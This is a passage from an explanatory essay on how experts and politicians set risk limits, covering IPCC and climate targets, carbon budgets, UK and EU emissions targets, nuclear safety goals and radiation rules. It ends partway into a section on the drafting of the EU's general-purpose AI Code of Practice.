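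Several of the authors then disagreed in the journal *Science* about what had happened. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi thought governments had cut information that anyone serious about climate policy needs, since the old two-way division of countries no longer described where emissions came from. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied that no way of grouping countries is neutral, and that using emissions per person or emissions since 1850 instead of income would have made different countries look bad. They thought the authors had taken a position in an ongoing negotiation, perhaps without meaning to, and that the delegates had noticed.

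Both readings seem partly right. The emissions data were sound, and nobody in Berlin showed otherwise. But choosing one grouping for the most widely read pages was a value judgment, and the authors could have reduced the problem by showing several groupings side by side. The consensus rule gave delegates little reason to ask for that, because deleting a figure was easier than agreeing on a better one.

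### The dispute over the next reports

Governments also control when reports appear, and they have not yet agreed on dates for the next three. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of climate action every five years, and the second ends in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments failed to agree for the sixth time in a row at the October meeting in Addis Ababa. One group of countries wants all three reports in time for the stocktake. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation afterwards.

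*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes the four options that remained when the Addis Ababa talks broke up. Two would finish all three reports by October 2028, and the others would leave one or two until 2029. Supporters of a later date object that the authors, selected only in August 2025, would have less than three years, and that fitting science to a negotiating calendar politicises the science. The objection about time has some force, since authors need time to review drafts properly. But a report that comes out after the stocktake cannot inform it, so a late date has political effects too.

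The dispute spread to the panel's budget, because some countries objected to proposals that seemed to favour a particular timetable. In early December 2026 an online meeting agreed on a partial budget for 2027. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to.

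Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that delegates postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The countries that prefer later reports may therefore get them without persuading the others.

### Where 2°C came from

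The IPCC has never recommended a temperature limit, so the 2°C figure came from elsewhere. The economist William Nordhaus suggested a similar limit in the mid-1970s. He reasoned that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years, and that staying within this range was a sensible first approximation. He admitted that this was an unsatisfactory way to set a standard, and he had not compared the damage at 2°C with the damage at 1.5 or 3°C.

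According to National Geographic, the 2°C figure gained prominence in the early 1990s, when several international scientific panels proposed it as a way to preserve the stable conditions of the past 12,000 years. In 1995, a German government advisory council published an unusually explicit calculation. The council took 16.1°C, the global average in the last warm period between ice ages, as the natural maximum, and added half a degree because modern societies can adapt. This gave a ceiling of 16.6°C, which was 1.3°C above the temperature at the time and about 2°C above the pre-industrial level. The half degree played the same role as a toxicologist's uncertainty factor, but it made the limit looser instead of stricter.

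The EU's environment ministers adopted a 2°C limit on warming in 1996. They paired it with a ceiling of 550 parts per million of atmospheric CO2, roughly double the pre-industrial concentration. By the IPCC's current best estimate, a doubling eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so the ceiling was too high to hold warming to 2°C. The ministers kept the temperature limit, and other governments gradually took it up. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a group of leaders recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. A year later, in Cancún, the parties to the UN climate convention formally adopted the limit.

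### How 1.5°C entered the Paris Agreement

Small island states had argued in Copenhagen that 2°C of warming would put some of them under water. They did not get the 1.5°C limit they wanted, but in Cancún they won a promise to review the 2°C limit. As part of that review, more than 70 scientists and other specialists answered questions from government delegates in an expert dialogue between 2013 and 2015. In their final report, the organisers rejected the idea that warming is safe up to 2°C. They advised treating 2°C as a line to defend and keeping warming as far below it as possible, though they acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

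The 2015 Paris Agreement commits governments to holding warming "well below" 2°C and to "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. Both figures refer to long-term averages, so a single year above 1.5°C, such as 2024, does not breach the agreement. Governments then asked the IPCC to study 1.5°C of warming, and in 2018 it projected that 70 to 90 per cent of tropical coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 per cent at 2°C. This is strong evidence that half a degree matters, but it came three years after governments had chosen the target. The decisive argument in Paris was about who would bear the harm, and the island states had made it before most of the research existed.

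### Whether science established a safe limit

Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016), in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, described the 2°C limit as a political consensus about what policymakers considered both achievable and tolerable. They wrote that no scientific assessment had clearly justified the limit as safe, so the common belief that scientists identified it as the boundary of safety was incorrect.

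The physical evidence shows no sharp step at 2°C. Knutti and colleagues note that average rainfall, for example, changes roughly in proportion to temperature. Many harms grow faster. The number of very hot days rises about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2°C. But these harms increase gradually, so there is no obvious point at which to set a limit. The risks also differ from place to place, and a limit based on the global average could leave half the world in danger. If the aim is to avoid every serious local risk, the world has probably passed the safe limit already.

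They still defend global temperature as the indicator because it has a long record, people understand it, and it rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 emitted. These reasons are mostly technical, which is a good case for having experts choose the indicator, even if they should not choose the target level.

Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, argued that the agreement "duly reflects" the science of systemic risk. Their case depends on tipping points, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and several of these may lie near the Paris range. Scientists could say much more about where to stop if they knew where the thresholds were, but they understand the consequences of crossing them better than their locations. How much margin to leave around an uncertain threshold is a question of inductive risk.

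Victor, who had objected to the Berlin deletions, wanted governments to drop the 2°C goal. In *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), he and his co-author argued for goals tied to what firms and governments can deliver. Such goals would be easier to manage, but unlike a temperature limit, they would not show even roughly how much harm people had agreed to accept.

### Carbon budgets and the choice of a probability

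A temperature limit becomes useful for policy once somebody converts it into a quantity of emissions. A carbon budget is the total CO2 that the world can still emit while staying below a given temperature. In its 2021 report on the physical climate, the IPCC estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Warming had averaged 1.07°C in 2010–2019, which left 0.43°C before 1.5°C. A simplified version of the calculation sets aside about 0.1°C for further warming from methane and other pollutants:

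(0.43 − 0.1) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 730 billion tonnes

This figure counts emissions from the middle of the decade. Subtracting the roughly 210 billion tonnes that people emitted between then and the end of 2019, and a little for effects such as thawing permafrost, leaves about 500 billion. But the climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate. At 0.63°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, the upper end of the IPCC's likely range, the same calculation leaves only about 300 billion. The IPCC therefore published a budget for each of several probabilities. The last column below assumes emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year.

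| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 2°C from 2020 (billion tonnes) | Budget for 1.5°C from 2020 (billion tonnes) | 1.5°C budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1,350 | 500 | mid-2032 |
| 67 per cent | 1,150 | 400 | end of 2029 |
| 83 per cent | 900 | 300 | mid-2027 |

Physics cannot determine which row to use. The formula for Rudner's drug and belt buckles shows what each choice implies. Somebody who accepts a 50 per cent chance treats overshooting 1.5°C and cutting emissions more than necessary as equally bad mistakes. Somebody who requires 67 per cent treats overshooting as twice as bad, and somebody who requires 83 per cent treats it as about five times as bad. The formula simplifies, because the harm from each mistake really depends on its size, but requiring a higher chance does mean treating overshooting as worse. A coal miner and a Pacific islander could reasonably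 choose different rows.

The Paris Agreement sets temperature goals without specifying the probability of meeting them. Researchers who model emission paths adopted their own conventions, usually a better than 50 per cent chance for 1.5°C and 67 per cent for 2°C. Germany's constitutional court relied on such choices in 2021, when it found the country's climate law partly unconstitutional. It used a national carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from an expert council. The council had chosen a limit of 1.75°C, a 67 per cent chance of meeting it, and a German share proportional to population. It stated these assumptions openly, but no legislature had voted on them.

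The IPCC's table is probably as good an example as exists of experts leaving a value choice entirely to others, but it still contains earlier choices. The percentages cover uncertainty about how temperature responds to CO2, but not the assumptions about methane and other pollutants, which could change any of the budgets by 220 billion tonnes or more.

Later estimates are lower, and they disagree. A team that updates the IPCC's indicators every year put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. The Global Carbon Project, a research network that tracks emissions, put it at 170 billion from the start of 2026. With emissions of about 42 billion tonnes a year, these budgets will fall to roughly 45 billion and 130 billion respectively by the end of 2026, or about one and three years of emissions. On the 2021 figures, the budget for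 an 83 per cent chance will be almost gone by then. Knutti and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the decisions needed for 1.5°C and for 2°C were very similar. That is harder to defend now that the Global Carbon Project's budget for 2°C is about six times its budget for 1.5°C.

### Advice and a vote in the United Kingdom

Governments have to turn these global figures into national targets. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent Climate Change Committee recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. The responsible minister proposes a limit to Parliament in an order, and must publish reasons if it differs from the committee's figure. Both Houses must approve the order, which they cannot amend.

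In February 2025 the committee recommended that emissions in 2040 be 87 per cent below the 1990 level (Carbon Brief, *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’*, 2025). In June 2026 the energy secretary proposed exactly the level the committee had advised, 535 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent for 2038 to 2042 (Miliband, 2026). Besides the 1.5°C goal, his reasons included jobs, public health and protection from volatile fuel prices.

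The carbon budget rested on political and economic judgments as well as science, though a junior minister, Katie White, called it "a science-led budget", according to Westminster Brief's *Climate Change* (2026). Parliament had already put the goal of net zero emissions by 2050 into law. To choose a path there, the committee had to estimate what heat pumps will cost and how willing people will be to eat less meat, and then judge how much change is reasonable to ask for. On 23 June the House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 to regret the order, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The motion cited higher energy prices and cuts in livestock numbers and meat consumption. Part of that dispute is about economic forecasts, but a committee of experts cannot settle whether the state should plan for people to eat less beef.

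The Lords' motion did not block the order. The Commons approved it the next day by 329 votes to 93, and TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that every Conservative and Reform UK MP who voted opposed it. MPs had a half-day debate, whereas Parliament had barely discussed the previous budget, according to Cooper's *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget* (2026).

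Ministers have so far set every carbon budget at the level the committee recommended. Much of the committee's influence comes from ministers' duty to explain any departure from its advice, and some comes from Parliament having to vote on the budget without amending it. But politicians still decide how to meet the budget, and they can also change the system. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in 2025 to repeal the Act.

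### Bargaining over the EU's 2040 target

The EU has a similar advisory board of 15 scientists, but member states and Parliament can rewrite a proposal as they negotiate. In 2023 the board recommended cutting net emissions by 90 to 95 per cent from the 1990 level by 2040. It started from modelled paths consistent with 1.5°C and discarded those it considered infeasible. It also found that the EU had already used up its share of the global emissions budget under some of the fairness principles it considered, so it advised the EU to pay for cuts abroad in addition to its own.

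In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a 90 per cent target but let countries meet part of it with international credits, which pay for emission cuts outside the EU. The credits could cover up to 3 per cent of the EU's 1990 emissions. The board had advised against using credits a month earlier and wanted the whole target met within the EU. National ministers raised the limit to 5 per cent in November, and the final law kept that limit.

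The 90 per cent target is still within the scientists' range, but foreign credits can now meet part of it. A 90 per cent cut at home leaves 10 tonnes of every 100 that the EU emitted in 1990. With the full allowance of credits, the EU can emit 15, which is 50 per cent more. The best argument for the credits is that a tonne genuinely saved in Kenya does the climate as much good as one saved in Poland and may cost less. Whether a given credit represents a genuine cut is a factual question, and many past schemes issued credits that did not. Elected ministers had the authority to disagree with the board about whether Europeans should pay for foreign cuts in addition to their own or instead of them, because that is a question of fairness. But the law still presents the target as 90 per cent, and voters have to read further to learn that the cut at home can be as low as 85 per cent.

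*EU Climate Policy to 2040* (Geden, Brazzola and colleagues, 2026) calls the target a key step forward and the start of a substantial realignment of the EU's main climate policies. Bargaining has moved on to those policies. According to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026), a leaked compromise on the EU's carbon market in November 2026 sought to shield industry from rising carbon costs, and environmental groups warned that its concessions on free emission allowances and international credits could undermine the 2040 target. The Commission has yet to propose the rules on which credits will count, but Oeko-Institut expects them by early 2027 (*International credits and post-2030 national climate targets*).

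## Nuclear safety codes and the acceptable risk of an accident

Nuclear regulation separates technical standards from decisions about acceptable risk more than climate policy does. Engineers write detailed codes for the parts of a plant, such as how thick a steel vessel has to be. Someone must also decide how likely an accident is allowed to be, and regulators in the United States and Britain have published numbers for this.

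### A private code that becomes law

American reactor builders have to follow the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body. Steam boilers used to explode often, and one explosion in 1905 killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. States began to pass conflicting boiler laws, so ASME published a common code in 1915. It added a section on nuclear components in 1963.

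Volunteers draft the code, most of them engineers who work for manufacturers, power companies, insurers, inspection firms or government agencies. Under the US system for accrediting standards, no single interest can normally hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. Members vote on every change, and the committee has to consider the objections of anyone who votes no. The public can comment too, but few people who live near a plant are likely to read a draft on weld inspection.

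These procedures do not always keep business interests out. In 1971 a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, the dominant seller of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, sat on the ASME subcommittee for such devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman arranged an official letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers. The US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law in 1982.

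Much of the code is settled engineering, but it also contains margins that somebody had to choose. For the steel of a typical reactor vessel, the code takes the stress at which the metal would tear and divides it by three. The minimum thickness of the vessel's wall is then:

thickness = P × R ÷ (S − P/2)

Here P is the design pressure, R the inner radius and S the permitted stress. With a pressure of 17.2 megapascals, a radius of 2.2 metres and steel that tears at 550 megapascals, S is a third of that, or 183 megapascals, and the wall must be about 22 centimetres thick. Dividing by four instead of three would make it 29 centimetres. For ordinary pressure vessels the divisor was five until the Second World War, when steel was short and the committee accepted four. Since 1999 it has been 3.5. Better steel and better inspection justify some of that change, but the committee of engineers is also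 making a value choice when it decides how much spare strength to require, much as toxicologists do when they use a factor of 100.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, gives the code legal force by incorporating it by reference into federal regulations. The regulation names particular editions, so a new edition has no legal force until the NRC adopts it. Agency engineers, some of whom sit on ASME's committees, review the new text. The NRC then takes public comments and attaches conditions where its staff disagree with the committee. Under a 1995 law, federal agencies must use private standards where practical, so the NRC mostly makes only minor changes to the code. But it has kept the power to reject new text, which US workplace regulators gave up in practice when they adopted hundreds of privately written chemical exposure limits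 at once.

### How the NRC chose 0.1 per cent

A nuclear plant can follow every safety code and still have an accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress left the regulator to define the phrase. For two decades regulators judged plants safe enough without saying how much risk remained, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 official history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

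The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 made that position hard to defend. A presidential commission told the NRC to explain what it considered safe enough. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing committee of outside experts, produced the first full set of trial numerical criteria, although the official history calls setting such criteria a mainly social and political task.

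The committee's proposal shows how many choices go into such numbers. It compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution it thought killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed allowing a nuclear plant to cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. It also gave extra weight to disasters by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. The exponent was a tentative answer to the ethical question of whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number of scattered deaths.

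Industry also proposed limits. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people accept. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed one in 100,000 for the most exposed neighbour. For an accident with a yearly chance of one in 10,000, two engineers at the reactor company General Atomics offered a limit of 100 cancer deaths under a "balanced" policy and 0.1 under an "emphasized" one. These last two limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody could have chosen between them by engineering calculation.

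The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft in 1982, began a trial of a revised version in 1983 and adopted the final policy in August 1986. Under the policy, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to individuals' lives. The policy also sets two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

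The NRC worked with an accidental death rate of about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and a cancer death rate of about 2 in 1,000. The objectives therefore come to:

- quick death: 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 1 in 2 million a year
- fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2/1,000 = 1 in 500,000 a year

Because the policy states a proportion, a literal reading would loosen the first objective whenever other accidents became more common. About 220,000 Americans died in accidents in 2023, nearly half of them from drug overdoses. At that rate, a plant could impose about a third more risk than the NRC's figure allows, even though overdoses have no bearing on reactor safety.

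The NRC's commissioners chose 0.1 per cent. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them, but Congress never voted on the number. The commissioners argued mainly that the ratio was low enough for people living or working near a plant to have no special concern about it. They added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. A survey could test what neighbours worry about, but the commissioners presented their claim about it as their own judgment. The figure stayed at 0.1 per cent from the 1982 draft to the final version.

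Which harms the objectives count may matter more than the percentage. Both objectives protect an average individual, so a plant beside a city can pass as easily as one beside a village, even though an accident near the city would kill many more people. Neither covers lost land. In 1985, NRC staff recommended that the goals leave out non-economic losses from damage to things such as farmland and water bodies, because these losses were hard to quantify. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan caused no early deaths from radiation, so a similar accident would barely count under the first objective. But more than 150,000 people left their homes, and Japanese authorities attribute over 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath.

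### One damaged core in 10,000 years

Checking a plant against the two objectives takes a long calculation that has to include the weather and how fast people would leave. The NRC therefore mostly uses a simpler proxy, the core damage frequency, which is the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats badly. The benchmark is one in 10,000, a figure that some researchers now want to adapt for AI. The industry forum had proposed this benchmark, and the NRC had included it in its 1982 draft. The commissioners left it out of the final policy in 1986 but endorsed it in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

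Dividing the first objective by the benchmark shows what the proxy assumes:

(1 in 2 million) ÷ (1 in 10,000) = 1 in 200

A reactor that just meets the benchmark also meets the objective if a core damage accident gives the average close neighbour less than a 1 in 200 chance of a quick death. NRC guidance adds that the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten of these accidents, so the neighbour's chance of a quick death after such a failure has to be below 1 in 20. For death from cancer, the same calculation gives a limit of 1 in 50 per core damage accident. Distance, wind and evacuation make these conditions plausible for most US plants.

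The benchmark applies to each reactor. The United States has about 95, so if each only just met it, core damage would occur somewhere in the country roughly once a century. If the world's roughly 440 reactors all only just met it, core damage would occur about once every 23 years.

The NRC also suggested limiting the chance of a large release of radioactivity to one in a million per year. Its staff spent years trying to define "large" and found that any definition made the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. In 1993 the commissioners allowed the staff to stop. A proxy that is simple to state can be stricter or looser than the goal it represents without anyone noticing, and the staff discovered this mismatch only by calculating it.

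None of these figures is formally binding. The commissioners said in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and a plant that complies with the regulations is presumed safe enough. But the figures have acquired legal weight in decisions about which safety improvements the NRC can require. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it for anything beyond that. To order an existing plant to make an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the expense. Staff screen such proposals by the change in core damage frequency, and can reject an upgrade that would reduce it too little.

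### How engineers calculate the risk

Engineers estimate core damage frequency with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. For each event, they draw a tree of the safety systems that have to respond, with branches for each system's success and failure. They estimate the chance of each failure from records of pumps, valves and human errors, multiply the chances along every path that ends in core damage, and add up the results. A fuller study also estimates how much radioactive material would escape the containment building and what doses people outside would receive.

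Suppose a plant loses its outside power 0.03 times a year and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 5 per cent of the time. If both fail, there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. The frequency of this accident is:

0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0000075 a year, or about 1 in 130,000

The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If one failure in 20 comes from a shared cause, such as bad fuel or the same mistake by the same mechanic, the result roughly doubles. If a flood disables both generators once in 1,000 years, flooding alone leads to core damage once in 10,000 years, which is equal to the entire benchmark.

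The first full assessment, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which had compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

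Risk estimates can depend heavily on who calculates them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and operator. The original studies made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times more likely, but after some recalculation it was only twice as likely. In 1987, the safety committee that had helped write the NRC's goals acknowledged a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". It also noted that the methods covered mainly a plant's design and very little of how well people ran it. The NRC had left sabotage out of its 1983 policy because there was no basis for measuring it.

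Accidents exposed particular gaps. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments turned down the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as important, and this helped restore the method's reputation. At Chernobyl in 1986 operators disabled safety systems for a test on a reactor whose design flaws nobody had fully explained to them. At Fukushima a tsunami of about 14 metres hit a plant designed for less than 6 and flooded most of its generators. Three cores melted, whereas engineers had usually assessed one reactor at a time. In 2008 the plant's owner had received a calculation that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but had not acted on it.

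That makes five badly damaged cores in around 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. At the benchmark rate, there would have been two. Five is too few for a firm conclusion, especially as three of them came from one tsunami and Chernobyl's design would not have met Western rules. But the record gives little support to claims that plants do much better than the benchmark.

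Risk estimates are more reliable for comparing options than for judging a plant against a fixed limit. An engineer deciding whether a third generator or a higher sea wall would help more can tolerate some errors, because an error that affects both options equally mostly cancels out. The same error remains when a regulator compares a plant's total estimated risk with a limit of one in 10,000. Anyone who uses that total to judge whether a plant is acceptable has to decide how much to allow for what the analysts have missed.

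### Sizewell B and the British limits

A public inquiry led to Britain's figures. From 1983 to 1985 the lawyer Frank Layfield heard evidence on whether to build a reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. He recommended approval but thought the public had too little information to understand how the state regulated nuclear safety. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". As a first step, he asked the safety regulator to publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

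The result was the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the executive revised in 1992. It acknowledged that many experts considered such figures too difficult for most people, or thought that public discussion would only provoke objections. It rejected that view and wrote that judgments about tolerable risk were "not matters for experts alone". It also distinguished accepting a risk from tolerating one. We accept a risk if we are prepared to take it more or less as it is, but we tolerate a risk to secure some benefit, on condition that someone keeps it under control and reduces it where possible.

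The executive divided risks into three bands. In the top band, a risk is intolerable whatever the benefits. In the bottom band, it is so small that the regulator need not ask for further safety measures. In between, the operator has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means spending money on safety until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

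The executive set the limits by looking at familiar dangers. People in the riskiest jobs, such as some miners, had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year, and the executive made this the most risk any worker should face. The limit for the public, who had not chosen the risk, was ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, about the risk of dying in a traffic accident. A second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, examined the 1988 document closely and led the executive to adopt a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. The lowest band of risk begins at about 1 in a million.

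| Figure | Whom it protects | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's upper limit, 1981 | Any member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Atomic Industrial Forum's goal, 1981 | The most exposed neighbour | 1 in 100,000 |
| NRC objective for cancer, 1986 | People within ten miles | 1 in 500,000 |
| NRC objective for quick death, 1986 | Average person within a mile | 1 in 2 million |
| British limit for existing plants | Any member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
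| British limit for new nuclear stations, 1992 | Any member of the public | 1 in 100,000 |

The American figures look stricter, but they are goals for plants in general, and meeting the British limit does not end an operator's duty. Suppose a new plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Over 40 years that is 0.4 expected deaths, so a device that halves the risk prevents 0.2. If a life is valued at £2 million, a regulator who only weighs costs against benefits will require the device if it costs up to £400,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means five times the benefit, a British operator has to pay up to £2 million for it. The NRC also has to justify any improvement it requires beyond adequate protection, while a British operator has to justify leaving one out.

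It is doubtful that the public did much to shape the British figures. Senior officials and outside specialists, including a psychologist and an expert on software reliability, prepared the text. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, 24 organisations and individuals sent comments. Still, the executive had published the figures and its reasons for them, so an inquiry could question them in public, and one figure became ten times stricter for new plants. The experts who criticised Layfield had expected less from public discussion.

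### The radiation model and the 2025 order

Regulators use separate rules for the small doses that workers and neighbours receive in normal operation, which limits on accidents barely address. They set fixed dose limits and require doses to be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. In the United States the annual limit is 5,000 millirems for a nuclear worker and 100 for a member of the public.

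ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, the straight line from high doses down to zero that Weinberg used for his mice. A common estimate is 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each 1,000 millirems. A worker who received the full limit every year for 45 years would have an extra risk of fatal cancer of about 11 per cent. The average worker with a measurable dose at a US plant receives around 100 millirems a year, which would add about 0.2 per cent over the same period. On this model, the limit alone would permit a serious danger, and most of the protection comes from the effort to keep doses far below it.

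*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that below a few hundred millirems, it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. Some radiation scientists think small doses do little or no harm because cells can repair the damage. Others point to a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, which found that cancer deaths rose with dose, at least as steeply at low doses as at high ones. In 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model.

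*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, adopt "science-based radiation limits", and finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The order said that models without a safe threshold "lack sound scientific basis" and lead to irrational results, such as protecting people from doses below natural levels. But whether a company may add to a natural risk is a value choice, and people who tolerate the radiation in granite may still object to additional radiation from a power station.

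By July 2026 the NRC had proposed to drop ALARA. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the dose limits would stay the same. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with stricter protective measures as workers' potential doses approach the limits. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the NRC was preparing to abandon the principle in late August, and that it had said in July that it expected to complete the new regulations in the coming months.

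The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" and not lowering the standard. He expected little change at large existing reactors but thought that companies with new, smaller designs could build faster if they knew exactly what the rules required. The complaint about ambiguity has some merit. *Will Politics Put More People's Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, defends ALARA but concedes that "reasonably achievable" has no legal definition, so regulated companies often interpret it themselves. It also points out that the straight-line model describes an average person and can miss people who are more sensitive to radiation.

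The proposal leaves the public limit at 100 millirems, so one early warning has not come true so far. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2025), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, had said that the order could lead to public exposures 100 to 1,000 times higher than the law permitted. The more serious concern is that doses will rise towards the limits once nobody has to justify them. The NRC replies that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects, and that it expects its remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses down. For a worker who receives the maximum dose every year, the first claim is hard to reconcile with the model the NRC defended in 2021.

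Even supporters of nuclear power have been cautious about the process. Writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, Greenwald (2026) argues in *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* that any change should follow the best available science and keep the public's trust. The order called the existing model unscientific before the NRC had begun its review. Nieh's main argument, that companies need clearer rules, would apply even if the straight-line model were correct. An elected president may reasonably make this policy argument about cost and speed, but it does not show that low doses are harmless.

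Congress can still intervene, as it has before. In 1986 and 1990 the NRC adopted policies that treated some doses as "below regulatory concern", meaning too small to regulate. Congress overturned those policies, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group that opposes the 2025 order.

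## The EU Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts

The European Union has tried a division of labour for AI similar to the American one for reactor vessels, where engineers write the code and a government regulator decides whether to give each edition the force of law. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act contains little detail on how to do this. Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, wrote the detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, delivered in July 2025.

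### Why the Act left the detail to a code

EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows such a standard, regulators presume it complies with the law. The AI Act uses the same method, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a year and a half after the Commission proposed the Act, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models late. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) note in *The AI Act's GPAI Code* that the Commission's 2023 request for AI standards did not cover these models.

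The negotiators also had a political reason to use a code, since it let them close a deal without agreeing on the detail. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reports that during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 they weakened most of the binding duties for general-purpose models and left important safeguards to a future code.

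Article 56 of the Act gave the job of organising codes of practice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. Independent experts drafted it, but if it was not ready by 2 August, or if the Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

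In July 2024 the AI Office invited companies, civil society groups and academics to take part, and asked independent experts to apply to lead the drafting. The Office chose the leaders itself, and the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the criteria as expertise, experience, independence, and a balance of gender and geography. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing and the international expertise of the leaders before the Office announced their names.

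| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
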